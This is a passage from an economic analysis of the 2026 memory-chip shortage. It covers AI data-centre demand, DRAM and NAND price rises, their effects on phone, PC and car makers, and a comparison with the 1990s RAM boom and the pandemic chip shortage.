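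The 40 per cent figure also compares a future target with past output. A South Korean presidential adviser said OpenAI wanted the wafers in 2029, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025). If the industry processes 3 million wafers a month by then, OpenAI's share would be 30 per cent.

OpenAI's share of the world's memory would be less than 40 per cent, because SK Group's letter covers HBM, which holds about a third as many bits per wafer as conventional memory. If 40 of every 100 wafers were HBM and the rest conventional, the HBM would supply 18 per cent of the bits (13.3 of 73.3 units, counting a conventional wafer as one unit). Some of that HBM would probably reach OpenAI inside processors from Nvidia or other suppliers, so adding OpenAI's 900,000 wafers to those companies' own orders would count some memory twice.

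The letters therefore took no memory off the market in 2025. They cannot have started the shortage, because spot prices had been climbing since May and the makers' stocks were already low in July. The letters may have made the shortage worse by frightening other buyers. The four American cloud companies asked Micron for open-ended orders in the same month as the letters, although there is no direct evidence that OpenAI's plans prompted those requests.

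By mid-2026 some customers had accepted firmer commitments. Micron had signed 16 agreements, most for three to five years, that required customers to buy fixed volumes. These agreements covered about 20 per cent of its DRAM volume over the period.

### Why a small gap moved prices so much

Comparing GF Securities' 4 per cent shortfall with the price rise for the whole first quarter of 2026 gives a broader estimate of elasticity than one month's price of a single type of DRAM. DRAMeXchange forecast that DRAM prices, including HBM, would rise by 80 to 85 per cent that quarter, close to Counterpoint's estimate. For changes this large, economists usually compare logarithms, because the size of a percentage change depends on where it starts. A rise of 85 per cent and the fall of 46 per cent that cancels it are the same change in opposite directions. If a rise of 85 per cent closed the gap, the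 logarithms give:

elasticity = ln(0.96) ÷ ln(1.85) = −0.041 ÷ 0.615 ≈ −0.07

At this elasticity, even a doubling of the price reduces purchases by less than 5 per cent.

The weakest figure in this calculation is the 4 per cent gap, which is probably too low because GF did not count low stocks. If the gap were 10 per cent, the elasticity would be −0.17, which is still very low.

The price rise is uncertain too. Counterpoint figures in ICTbusiness' *Samsung Reclaims Top Memory Spot in 4Q25* show that prices had already risen by more than 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. If both increases were needed to close a 4 per cent gap, the price rose by almost 180 per cent and the elasticity is −0.04. The gap may not have closed, since makers were still turning customers away. In that case, balancing the market would have taken a higher price, and the elasticity would be even closer to zero.

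An elasticity estimate also assumes that buyers respond only to the current price. In early 2026 many bought more because they expected to pay more later. This raised demand, so part of the price increase came from fear of further rises and would disappear if buyers stopped expecting them. The estimate therefore describes a few months of panic buying and is a poor guide to the longer run.

An average also hides differences between buyers. Suppose data centres take 65 per cent of memory and do not cut their purchases at any price. The other buyers then have to absorb the whole shortfall. A shortfall of 4 per cent of the market is more than 11 per cent of what they normally buy. If a price rise of 85 per cent makes them give that up, their elasticity is about −0.2. Phone and PC makers may therefore be roughly three times as sensitive to price as the market as a whole. They face the full price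 increase because the largest buyers barely respond to it.

### Whether makers were chasing HBM profits

Many accounts, including one S&P Global published in January 2026, say that makers favoured HBM because it was more profitable. This explanation is convincing for the years up to 2025. Reuters reported that competition from ChangXin, a Chinese maker of cheaper DRAM, gave Samsung and SK Hynix another reason to move to more expensive products.

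HBM needs about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits, so it has to sell for about three times as much per bit to earn the same revenue per wafer. TrendForce found in December 2025 that HBM3E had previously cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, so a wafer of HBM earned 1.3 to 1.7 times as much as a wafer of DDR5. TrendForce expected that price ratio to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026, which would leave a wafer of HBM earning at most two-thirds as much as a wafer of DDR5.

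The price of HBM fell behind that of conventional DRAM because makers negotiate it once a year. Nvidia began talks for 2026 in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, and the early prices were well below those of 2025. Makers later renegotiated some of these contracts, but the price of conventional DRAM changed every quarter and rose much faster. Analysts' forecasts that S&P Global collected in January put the 2026 rise in Samsung's price per bit at 116 per cent for conventional DRAM and 8 per cent for HBM.

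In October 2025, TrendForce predicted in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E during 2026. In June 2026, TrendForce reported that this had happened in the first quarter, when a wafer of 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules began to earn more revenue and more profit than a wafer of HBM. Micron's results fit that timing. In the quarter to November 2025, its cloud unit, which sells its HBM, still had a higher gross margin than its phone and PC unit, at 66 per cent compared with 54 per cent. But the phone and PC unit's margin had risen by 17 percentage points in three months, while the cloud unit's had risen by only 6.

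By December 2025, some makers had begun moving wafers back to conventional DRAM for the higher immediate profit. But TrendForce still expected HBM's share of wafers to rise from 18 per cent at the end of 2025 to 22 per cent a year later and 30 per cent at the end of 2027. This was partly because of contracts. Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026 before conventional DRAM became more profitable.

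Makers also expected to recover the difference later. They could cite the high price of DDR5 in the talks for 2027, since they would have a reason to make less HBM if customers refused to pay more for it. Jie reported that TrendForce forecast a 121 per cent rise in the average price of HBM in 2027, partly because more of it would be the expensive HBM4. By the end of October 2026 Samsung had sold all the HBM it planned to make in 2027, and SK Hynix's customers were asking for more than twice as much as it could supply.

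## What the 2026 shortage did to prices, devices and profits

The contract price of conventional DRAM rose about fivefold between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Phone and PC makers raised their own prices, put less memory in some models and stopped selling many of their cheapest models. Memory makers reported record profits, almost entirely because of higher memory prices.

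### Contract prices quarter by quarter

DRAMeXchange's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications* (2026) reported TrendForce's forecast of 5 January 2026 that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise by 55 to 60 per cent in the first quarter. Four weeks later, TrendForce raised the forecast to 90 to 95 per cent in *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). Prices actually rose by 93 to 98 per cent, according to DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026).

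TrendForce forecast in February that PC memory prices would rise the most, by more than 100 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for server and phone memory. PC sales at the end of 2025 had been better than expected, and even large PC makers with a guaranteed share of supply were running down their stocks.

The table gives the actual change in DRAM prices for the first two quarters and TrendForce's forecasts for the other three. The NAND figures are all forecasts. The last column multiplies the DRAM changes together, starting from 100 in the third quarter of 2025.

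| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash | DRAM price level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +45–50% | – | 145–150 |
| First quarter of 2026 | +93–98% | +55–60% | 280–297 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | +58–63% | +70–75% | 442–484 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | +13–18% | +10–15% | 500–571 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | +10–15% | – | 550–657 |

EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* forecast that contract prices would rise in the second quarter. By July the increases were slowing because phone and PC makers could afford little more, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). Some memory makers had also included expected increases in their second-quarter prices, which left less to add in the third.

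Prices rose by a smaller percentage at the end of 2026 than a year earlier, but the increase in dollars per gigabyte was at least as large. A rise of 10 to 15 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2026 adds 50 to 86 points to the price level in the table, while the rise of 45 to 50 per cent a year earlier added 45 to 50 points.

### Chip prices and shop prices

Buyers with contracts paid $8.70 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip in October 2025, but by September 2026 they were paying $48, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. That is 5.5 times as much, in line with the table. Each chip holds 2 gigabytes, so the eight chips needed for a PC with 16 gigabytes of memory cost $70 at the October price and $384 at the September price.

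The older DDR4 still cost more per gigabyte. An 8-gigabit (one-gigabyte) DDR4 chip cost $27.50 in October 2026, while the DDR5 chip cost $24 a gigabyte.

Shop prices rose sooner than contract prices. In China, a 16-gigabyte DDR5 module cost about 300 yuan in September 2025 and at least four times as much, 1,200 to 1,400 yuan, in January 2026, according to *IDC：Q3全球PC出货量同比下滑20.1%，惠普降30.9%、联想降22.6%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Contract prices did not reach four times their earlier level until the second quarter.

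Chinese shop prices and worldwide contract prices are not strictly comparable, but the difference in timing makes sense because shops depend more on the spot market, where prices had been rising since May 2025.

### What Counterpoint's figures imply about the average price

Counterpoint reported that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, at just under $200 billion. Its analyst Jeongku Choi said that shipments, measured in bits, had risen by only about 4 per cent. Revenue was therefore 4.69 times its earlier level and shipments 1.04 times theirs:

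average price = 4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5 times the year before

This assumes that both figures compare the quarter with the same quarter of 2025. TechRadar gives them together but says shipments rose "in the quarter", so Choi may have been comparing shipments with the second quarter. If shipments instead grew by 20 per cent over the year, as Micron had forecast for 2026, the average price was 3.9 times as high as a year earlier. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that memory costs for phone makers had risen by about 350 per cent in a year, also to 4.5 times their earlier level. IDC, a research firm that tracks sales of phones and PCs, probably included NAND flash in that figure, so the agreement is partly luck. Even on the lower estimate, higher prices produced nearly all the growth in revenue.

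The average DRAM price rose less than the contract price of conventional DRAM, partly because the average includes HBM, and makers had mostly fixed HBM prices in annual contracts. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, but its share of DRAM revenue fell.

Counterpoint put the average price in the third quarter at $1.90 a gigabit, or $15.20 a gigabyte. If that was 4.5 times the price a year earlier, a gigabyte cost about $3.40 then.

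### Who got memory and on what terms

Memory makers considered more than price when deciding whom to supply. In February, TrendForce reported that they were dividing their output according to what they judged each customer really needed, while trying to keep their most important customers satisfied. TSMC had done much the same in 2021.

Many buyers' contracts became shorter, but several American cloud companies signed agreements lasting more than one year. These agreements also limited how much memory makers could raise prices for those companies, according to DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). IDC estimated that by December, supply agreements and fixed orders for AI took up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity, leaving everyone else to compete for the rest.

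The timing of a contract also mattered because prices were rising so fast. Most American phone brands had begun settling their first-quarter contracts in late 2025. Chinese brands were still finishing their contracts for the previous quarter in early 2026, and TrendForce did not expect much progress on their first-quarter contracts until late February.

Phone makers had regained some bargaining power by the third quarter. They held an average of 12 to 14 weeks' stock and could wait, so the talks stalled and TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* put the rise in phone memory prices at 8 to 13 per cent. TrendForce forecast a rise of 13 to 18 per cent for server memory, despite the limits in the cloud companies' agreements.

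In December 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand, and ship the last products by the end of February 2026. Micron said it wanted to improve supply to larger customers in faster-growing markets. People who built or upgraded their own PCs could still buy from other brands, but most of those brands have to buy their chips from Micron or its competitors.

Makers also gave more of their NAND capacity to data-centre drives. TrendForce expected the price of those drives to rise by 53 to 58 per cent in the first quarter, so cloud companies faced higher storage prices too, despite their large orders.

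Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in the autumn that it was "quite terrible" for so much of the world's limited DRAM to sit in personal computers. After a backlash, he said the remark had been taken out of context.

### Cheap phones disappear

Phone makers sold 255.3 million smartphones in the third quarter of 2026, 22 per cent fewer than a year earlier. This was the steepest fall IDC had recorded in any quarter. Counterpoint estimated a fall of 20 per cent, to the lowest third-quarter level since 2012 (Rojas, 2026, *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*).

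On 3 December, Gangwar (2026) reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* that IDC expected phone shipments to fall by 14 per cent in 2026 as a whole and the average price to rise by 28.7 per cent. That would mean 1.09 billion phones at an average of about $585 each. Buyers would spend about 11 per cent more in total than in 2025 (0.86 × 1.287 ≈ 1.11).

Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of cheaper phones than of expensive ones. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (December 2025) put memory at 15 to 20 per cent of the cost of parts in a mid-range phone and 10 to 15 per cent in an expensive one. If memory prices then rose by 350 per cent and nothing else changed, the parts would cost 53 to 70 per cent more for the mid-range phone and 35 to 53 per cent more for the expensive one. The true increases were smaller, because memory prices had already risen by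 the time IDC estimated these shares and large makers had supply contracts. Expensive phones also have larger profit margins to absorb the cost.

The cheapest phones were hit hardest. At Counterpoint's average price, 4 gigabytes of DRAM cost about $61 in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $13.50 a year earlier. For a phone that sells for less than $100, that leaves little money for the screen, battery, processor and storage. Makers shipped 173 million phones in that price range in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, shipments in the range were almost 60 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026).

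Phones below $200 accounted for 533 million shipments in 2025. In December, IDC forecast about 180 million for 2027. Its previous forecast for that year was 285 million, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026).

This shift accounts for part of the rise in the average price. If phones below $200 cost $120 on average and all phones kept their 2025 prices, the fall in the cheap phones' share of shipments, from 42 per cent in 2025 to 19 per cent in 2027, would raise the average from about $455 to $588. IDC forecast an average of $682 for 2027, so this shift could account for more than half of the two-year increase. This estimate is a little high, because some phones leave the cheap group only because their price rises, for example from $180 to $220. Even so, a typical buyer of an expensive phone faces a much smaller increase than the rise in the average price.

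Some buyers paid the old price for a phone with less memory and storage. One that would have had 12 gigabytes of memory and 256 gigabytes of storage a year earlier might now have 8 and 128, according to IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026). IDC expected other people to keep their old phones, buy used ones or, in some poorer countries, go back to phones that only call and text.

The losses followed the same pattern across regions. In May, IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) forecast that shipments would fall by 23 per cent in the Middle East and Africa, but by only 6.3 per cent in North America, where 60 per cent of phones sold in the first quarter cost more than $800. It attributed part of the decline to the war between the United States and Iran, which had raised oil prices and transport costs.

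Apple and Samsung, which had secured their memory early and sold mainly more expensive phones, both gained market share. In August, Popal and colleagues expected iPhone shipments to fall by 1.3 per cent in 2026 and Android shipments by 24.3 per cent.

### PCs, consoles and small manufacturers

The fall in PC sales came later and more suddenly. PC makers and shops stocked up early in the year, ahead of price increases. Shipments fell by 4.9 per cent in the second quarter, the first decline after nine quarters of growth (Ubrani and Bouchard, *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow*, 2026). In the third quarter they fell by 20.1 per cent, to 62.7 million. Part of that drop reflects sales brought forward, so it exaggerates the loss of demand. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) described the drop as a "pull-in hangover" combined with limited supply.

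IDC had expected the largest PC makers to gain from the shortage because they could commit to big orders. But in the third quarter HP's shipments fell by 30.9 per cent, Dell's by 25 per cent and Lenovo's by 22.6 per cent, all more than the market as a whole. Their combined market share fell by 4.2 percentage points. Apple's shipments fell by only 11.3 per cent. HP, Dell and Lenovo may have stocked up more than smaller makers earlier in the year. If so, they could recover some of their share later. So far, their size has protected them less than size has protected Apple and Samsung in the phone market.

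In June IDC (2026) forecast that the average PC would cost 17 per cent more in 2026. The increase might have been larger without competition from Apple's new MacBook Neo notebook, which kept some cheap models on sale. According to Gangwar, IDC said in December that some holiday deals still offered laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory for less than $500. At September's contract price, the DDR5 chips alone would have cost $384, so these laptops very probably contained memory their makers had bought earlier or on better terms.

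Consoles are harder to adapt, because games are written for a fixed amount of memory and makers keep the same design for years. The PlayStation 5 has 16 gigabytes, which at Counterpoint's average DRAM prices would have cost about $54 in the third quarter of 2025 and $243 a year later, although consoles use graphics DRAM, whose price may differ. In February, Mochizuki's Bloomberg article reported that Sony was considering delaying its next PlayStation to 2028 or even 2029, and that Nintendo was considering raising the price of the Switch 2.

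Small manufacturers couldn't offer large orders and had little cash to build up stocks. IDC expected local PC brands, firms that assemble unbranded machines, and people who build their own gaming PCs to suffer more than the large PC makers. The shortage also affected makers of smart glasses, wearables and industrial machines. IDC's Francisco Jeronimo told Fierce Sensors, in *Memory chip shortage and soaring prices?*, that the shortage could threaten the survival of some brands.

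### How far IDC's forecasts moved

In November 2025 IDC expected phone shipments to fall by just 0.9 per cent in 2026, according to Developing Telecoms (2026), and PC shipments to fall by 2.4 per cent. The table shows how IDC's forecasts for 2026 changed over the following year. The price changes for February and May are calculated from its forecasts of shipments and total sales.

| Date of forecast | Phone shipments | Average phone price | PC shipments |
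|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | – | −2.4% |
| December 2025 (worst case) | −5.2% | +6–8% | −8.9% |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +14% | −11.3% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | +21% | – |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | +27.6% | – |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | +28.7% | −13.9% |

IDC's mid-December worst-case scenario was out of date within ten weeks. Its error was larger for prices than for shipments. The average phone price is now expected to rise more than three times as much as in that scenario.

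Between August and December, IDC raised its forecast for 2026 phone shipments by about 34 million but cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million. In October it noted that some phone makers had raised their production plans because they expected parts to be even harder to get in 2027. Some of the phones added to the 2026 forecast were therefore probably built early. In February IDC had expected shipments to grow by 1.9 per cent in 2027, but by December it expected them to fall by a further 12.6 per cent.

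### Profits and losses

Samsung made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion) across all its businesses, including NAND, in the third quarter of 2026. That is almost twice the combined revenue of all DRAM makers a year earlier, which was about $43 billion. SK Hynix and Micron also reported record profits.

Revenue at first grew faster for makers that sold more conventional DRAM. In the first quarter of 2026, Samsung's DRAM revenue rose 93.4 per cent from the previous quarter, to $37.3 billion, and Micron's rose 81.6 per cent, to $21.8 billion. SK Hynix's rose less, by 62.5 per cent to $28.0 billion, partly because contract prices for HBM had fallen, according to Evertiq (2026).

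The shortage also hurt Samsung, whose phone and network division made an operating loss in the third quarter even though the company was gaining market share in phones. A secure supply of memory helped the division keep selling phones but did not make them profitable.

Device makers' revenue held up better than their shipments. PC revenue rose in the second quarter of 2026 even as shipments fell, because PC makers had raised their prices. But much of the extra money went to the memory makers.

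Consumers nevertheless paid only a small part of the memory makers' extra income. At the average DRAM price of a year earlier, third-quarter revenue would have been about $44 billion, with shipments up 4 per cent. Higher prices added roughly $155 billion in that quarter alone. IDC's forecasts imply that phone buyers would spend about $60 billion more in all of 2026 than in 2025, and that total spending on PCs would barely change. Phone and PC makers absorbed some of the cost, but most of the money must have come from the companies building data centres.

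## The three shortages side by side

Commentators often attribute the pandemic chip shortage to logistics and the 2026 memory shortage to demand. Alex He writes in *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* that the earlier shortage came largely from "logistics and temporary disruptions", while the new one comes from a lasting change in what memory makers produce. Price and sales figures offer a way to check this.

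### The price-and-quantity test

A fall in supply alone raises the price and lowers the quantity sold, while a rise in demand alone raises both. The San Francisco Federal Reserve's *How Much Do Supply and Demand Drive Inflation?* (2022) and the St. Louis Fed's *Supply, Demand and the Post-Lockdown Inflation Surge* (2025) use this rule to sort the inflation of 2021 and 2022 into supply-driven and demand-driven parts.

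Both branches compare prices and quantities with their expected trend rather than with the previous period. This matters for memory because a price that merely stops falling can be a sign of shortage.

The test doesn't show how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price, as the St. Louis Fed notes. When fabs are already full, they can produce little more at any price, so a jump in demand raises the price and leaves the quantity almost unchanged. That result looks much the same as a small fall in supply, and telling them apart requires other evidence.

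### The 1990s and the pandemic

Demand drove the RAM boom of the 1990s. Between 1993 and 1995 the number of megabytes sold nearly tripled, while the price held steady instead of falling. In 1996 the price collapsed while sales kept growing, which points to a large increase in supply.

The pandemic shortage gives the same result as the 1990s boom for the chip industry as a whole. Reuters' *Global chip sales hit record in 2021, will grow 8.8% in 2022* (2022) reported that 2021 was the first year since 2018 with sales of more than a trillion chips. The record 1.15 trillion sold that year was therefore at least 15 per cent more than in 2020. Revenue rose 26.2 per cent, so the average revenue per chip also rose, by up to 10 per cent.

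The shortage of chips for car makers is harder to explain, but the better explanation is higher demand combined with years of slow growth in mature-node capacity. In early 2021, unit sales of power-management chips fell by less than 1 per cent while their price rose. On their own, these figures suggest a fall in supply, but such a small drop is also consistent with higher demand when production lines are full. The US Commerce Department's survey found demand well above its 2019 level.

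The test gives the opposite result for cars. Car makers built millions fewer vehicles than planned, and prices rose. Both the St. Louis Fed and the San Francisco Fed found that the rise in new-car prices was largely supply-driven, although they disagree about inflation as a whole. The San Francisco Fed classed many goods people used at home, such as furniture, toys and video equipment, as demand-driven. Higher demand for chips had reduced the supply of cars, which probably explains why so many people remember the shortage as a failure of supply.

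### How much of "logistics-driven" survives

If logistics means transport, very little of the label survives, since the main bottleneck was factory capacity.

"Temporary disruptions" better describes the pandemic chip shortage. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed factory fires, winter storms, energy shortages and Covid-19 closures among its causes. Companies that answered the department's survey mainly stressed that demand had exceeded forecasts and that outside events, particularly Covid-19 closures, had interrupted production. These interruptions worsened and prolonged the shortage, but it had begun before the worst of them. The department also reported that equipment for making older chips had been in short supply since before 2020.

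Logistics can also mean how companies order and store parts, and in that sense it explains much of why car makers in particular ran short of chips. Better planning would have got them chips sooner, but the fabs were full, so other buyers would have had to wait instead.

The pandemic shortage was therefore also driven mainly by demand, and Mochizuki's Bloomberg article correctly attributed it to a surge in demand. Supply disruptions played a much larger part than in 2026, but the two shortages differ less than is commonly suggested.

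### Higher demand that works like a supply cut

In 2026 the test is easiest to apply to NAND flash. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reported that third-quarter revenue was about 400 per cent higher than a year earlier, while makers had shipped 14 per cent more bits. The average price per bit was therefore about 4.4 times its earlier level (5 ÷ 1.14).

DRAM revenue was $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). A year later it was $192.6 billion, or 4.65 times as much, according to TrendForce figures in 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). For 2026 as a whole, Micron forecast shipment growth of about 20 per cent and Counterpoint about 24 per cent, SemiMedia reported. If third-quarter shipments grew at those rates from a year earlier, the average price was 3.8 to 3.9 times as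 high. Counterpoint's figure of 4 per cent growth in shipments would give 4.5 times, but it compares the third quarter with the second, not with a year earlier, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026).

Growth of 20 to 24 per cent is close to normal for DRAM, so the quantity was roughly on trend while the price was far above it. A rough calculation shows how much demand must have grown. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.1, a price 3.9 times as high would by itself reduce purchases by 13 per cent. But purchases rose by 20 per cent, so at the old price buyers would have wanted about 37 per cent more than a year before:

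growth in demand = 1.20 × 3.9^0.1 ≈ 1.37

With an elasticity of −0.2, the figure is 58 per cent. Both figures include memory that customers bought to stockpile. If demand had not grown, sales would have had to fall by 13 to 24 per cent to explain the price, and no such fall occurred.

Phone and PC makers nevertheless experienced something very like a supply cut. Suppose memory manufacturers ship 100 units one year and 120 the next, while data centres increase their purchases from 50 to 76. The supply left for everyone else, which economists call the residual supply, then falls from 50 units to 44, a drop of 12 per cent in a year when output rose by 20 per cent. Data centres take 63 per cent of the total in this example. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* cites a range of 50 to 70 per cent for 2026.

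Phone shipments fell by 22 per cent in the third quarter while average prices rose, so the test gives the same result for phones as it did for cars in 2021. Phone makers are therefore right to complain of a supply shortage, even though the shortage in the memory market is demand-driven.

### The main figures

The table's price and quantity figures cover different periods and products, so they show only the direction and rough size of each change.

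| | 1990s RAM boom | Pandemic chip shortage | 2026 memory shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce product | DRAM, mostly for PCs | Mature-node chips of many kinds | Almost all DRAM and NAND flash |
| Trigger | Windows and rising PC sales, after years of low investment | Demand from people at home, then the return of car orders to full fabs | AI data centres, after makers had started few new fabs |
| Price change | +3% per megabyte, 1993–1995, instead of a steep fall | More than +20% in a year for 32-bit microcontrollers | Average DRAM price up to 3.8–3.9 times its level in a year |
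| Quantity change | 2.8 times as many megabytes, 1993–1995 | At least +15% for all chips in 2021, roughly flat for the scarcest | About +20–24% for DRAM in 2026 (forecasts) |
| Duration | Autumn 1992 to winter 1995–1996 | Late 2020 to mid-2023 for cars | Spot prices rising since May 2025; not over in December 2026 |
| Number of makers | About 20 | Many, but often only one approved for a given part | Three with 87% of DRAM revenue |
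| Ending | Glut; price down 64% in 1996 | Weaker demand for electronics, then a slow recovery in car chips | Still open |

The 87 per cent figure comes from TrendForce's third-quarter market shares, as reported by 박 (2026) in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. CSIS puts the three largest makers' share of world supply at 95 per cent, which looks too high now that ChangXin alone has about 9 per cent of DRAM revenue.

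### One scarce part or many

Production is hard to plan when many parts are scarce. If a product needs 100 different chips and each has a 99 per cent chance of being in stock, the chance that all 100 are in stock is only 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). During the pandemic, a car maker could solve one shortage and then find that a different chip was delaying production. In 2026, a phone maker at least knows that the scarce part will be memory.

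Manufacturers can also cope with a memory shortage by putting less memory in each product. They can sell a phone with 8 gigabytes instead of 12, whereas a car needs a complete brake controller. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* found that high costs were pushing buyers towards modules with less capacity. But nearly every electronic product needs some memory, so the shortage affects a wider range of products. Ericsson, for example, reported higher costs for its mobile-phone base stations, according to CSIS.

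In 2021, the shortage mostly meant longer waits for customers. Average lead times doubled, while prices of even the scarce chips rose by far less than memory prices in 2026. Many of those chips were specific to one customer's product, and chipmakers had long relationships to protect. Memory is a commodity, so any buyer can bid for it. As a result, Samsung's phone division reportedly wanted to avoid making phones that would earn little or nothing. Sharma (2026), in *Samsung reportedly can't make a profit on its phones*, passed on a Korean press report that the division had asked suppliers to cut production by 20 to 30 per cent in the fourth quarter. Toyota, by contrast, cut output in 2021 because it lacked parts.

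The 1990s boom was closer to the pandemic shortage in this respect, although the scarce product was memory. Japanese makers rationed chips and held contract prices steady to keep their customers. Whether a memory shortage leads to high prices therefore depends partly on how makers choose to sell.

That choice helps determine who profits. In 2021 the missing chips stayed cheap, so car makers that could get them profited from the shortage of finished cars. In 2026 the memory makers charge so much for memory that they keep most of the gain. Smaller makers of older memory have also profited, because the three large makers have moved to newer processes. 박 reported that third-quarter revenue at two Taiwanese makers rose by 59.9 per cent to $4.18 billion at Nanya and by 48.9 per cent at Winbond.

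A shortage of one part also reduces demand for the parts that go with it. PC makers in 2021 had plenty of memory because they lacked other chips. In February 2026 memory was the scarce part, so SMIC, China's largest foundry, was receiving fewer orders for chips for cheap and mid-range products, according to Yicai Global's *SMIC Fourth-Quarter Profit Jumps 23% as China’s Chip Self-Sufficiency Push Pays Off*. SMIC moved capacity to memory and other products in demand.

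This shift could spread the shortage to other kinds of chips. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the company was trying to switch some microcontroller capacity to memory. According to a transcript by 業績會第一現場, *SMIC Q4 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast*, other foundries were closing old lines and display driver prices had stopped falling. If enough foundries follow SMIC, some of the shortages of 2021 could return.

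### Panic buying

On the same call, Zhao warned that panic was exaggerating the demand for memory. He compared buyers to a traveller who urgently needs one plane ticket and asks three airlines for it, so that one passenger looks like three. Zhao, who had been through five memory cycles, also said that distributors were holding large stocks and refusing to sell them while prices were still under negotiation. This makes memory scarcer at first, but the stocks add to supply when distributors sell them.

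Buyers had behaved similarly after the 1993 resin explosion and during the pandemic. Memory stocks in 2026 give some support to Zhao's view. Phone makers held 12 to 14 weeks' supply in the third quarter, whereas buyers in 2021 had nearly run out of the scarcest chips. If phone makers decided that 8 weeks was enough, they could skip at least four weeks of purchases without building fewer phones.

Zhao's timing was less accurate. He expected makers to add capacity within about nine months, distributors to release their stocks and the market for cheaper phones to recover. But by November phone makers were still cutting production and memory prices were still rising. Zhao also had a commercial reason to be optimistic, because SMIC sells other chips for phones and was urging its customers not to cancel too many orders.

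Long contracts have not stopped the extra orders either. 第一财经 reported that in the third quarter, North American cloud companies finished negotiating multi-year supply agreements and then ordered more server memory on top. These orders were the main reason contract prices rose that quarter. The companies may need the extra memory, but since they already have guaranteed supplies, they may also be building a reserve.

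### Car makers in 2026

Car makers had reason to fear a repeat of the 2021 chip shortage. S&P Global's *Navigating the upcoming automotive DRAM chip shortage* (November 2025) warned of a shortage beginning in the first quarter of 2026. According to CarExpert, an Australian car site, Matthew Beecham of S&P Global predicted that prices of DRAM for cars could rise by 70 to 100 per cent, causing panic buying and production stoppages. In February 2026, Counterpoint's MS Hwang told Mochizuki's team that signs of panic buying had appeared.

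Cars mostly use DDR4 and its low-power version, LPDDR4. The large memory makers had planned to phase out both, and car makers cannot quickly change suppliers. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Crisis in the Automotive Industry* (2026) reported that Samsung was expected to keep making the car versions until early 2027, while SK Hynix had announced no plans for them beyond 2026. Moving to the newer LPDDR5 gives car makers a part that should stay in production longer, but also puts them in competition with data centres.

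Higher memory prices add much more to the cost of a car that uses a lot of memory. At Counterpoint's average DRAM price of $15.20 a gigabyte, 8 gigabytes cost about $120, up from $31 a year earlier. The Chinese car maker XPeng uses 64 gigabytes with its self-driving chips, which would cost about $970, up from $250. Memory that meets the standards for cars probably costs more. UBS, an investment bank, thought Tesla and Rivian were more exposed than Ford and General Motors because they rely heavily on self-driving systems, CarExpert reported. ArcaMax pointed out that traditional car makers can also leave out some features to save memory.

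So far the shortage has hurt the car industry mainly by raising costs. General Motors expected DRAM, exchange rates and more expensive materials to add $1 billion to $1.5 billion to its expenses in 2026, according to CBT News. In July, Morales (2026) reported in *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars* that General Motors had issued a further warning and that the Chinese car maker BYD had raised its price for driver assistance by 20 per cent. By November, memory prices had added about €2 billion to the costs of the parts supplier Bosch, according to Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits*.

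These are large sums, but memory is a small part of the cost of a car, so most car makers can afford to outbid a maker of cheap phones. In 2021, paying more helped them little because production lines were full. Ford and General Motors have also signed supply agreements directly with Micron, which they had not done with most chipmakers before the pandemic.

### Which remedies work

Clearing a port helps when finished goods are waiting outside it, but it does not relieve a lack of fabs, which was the main problem in 2021 and is again in 2026. Reopening the packaging plants in Malaysia and Vietnam brought quick relief in late 2021 because wafers were waiting there. Memory makers in 2026 have no comparable backlog to release.

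Many proposed remedies would change who gets memory without increasing the supply. Nine American industry associations asked the government to ensure that consumer-goods companies get a share of existing capacity, according to CSIS. This would help phone and PC makers at the expense of data centres. Long-term agreements also redistribute the shortage. They cap the price of nearly half of all DRAM purchases, 第一财经 reported, so buyers without one face more of the price increase.

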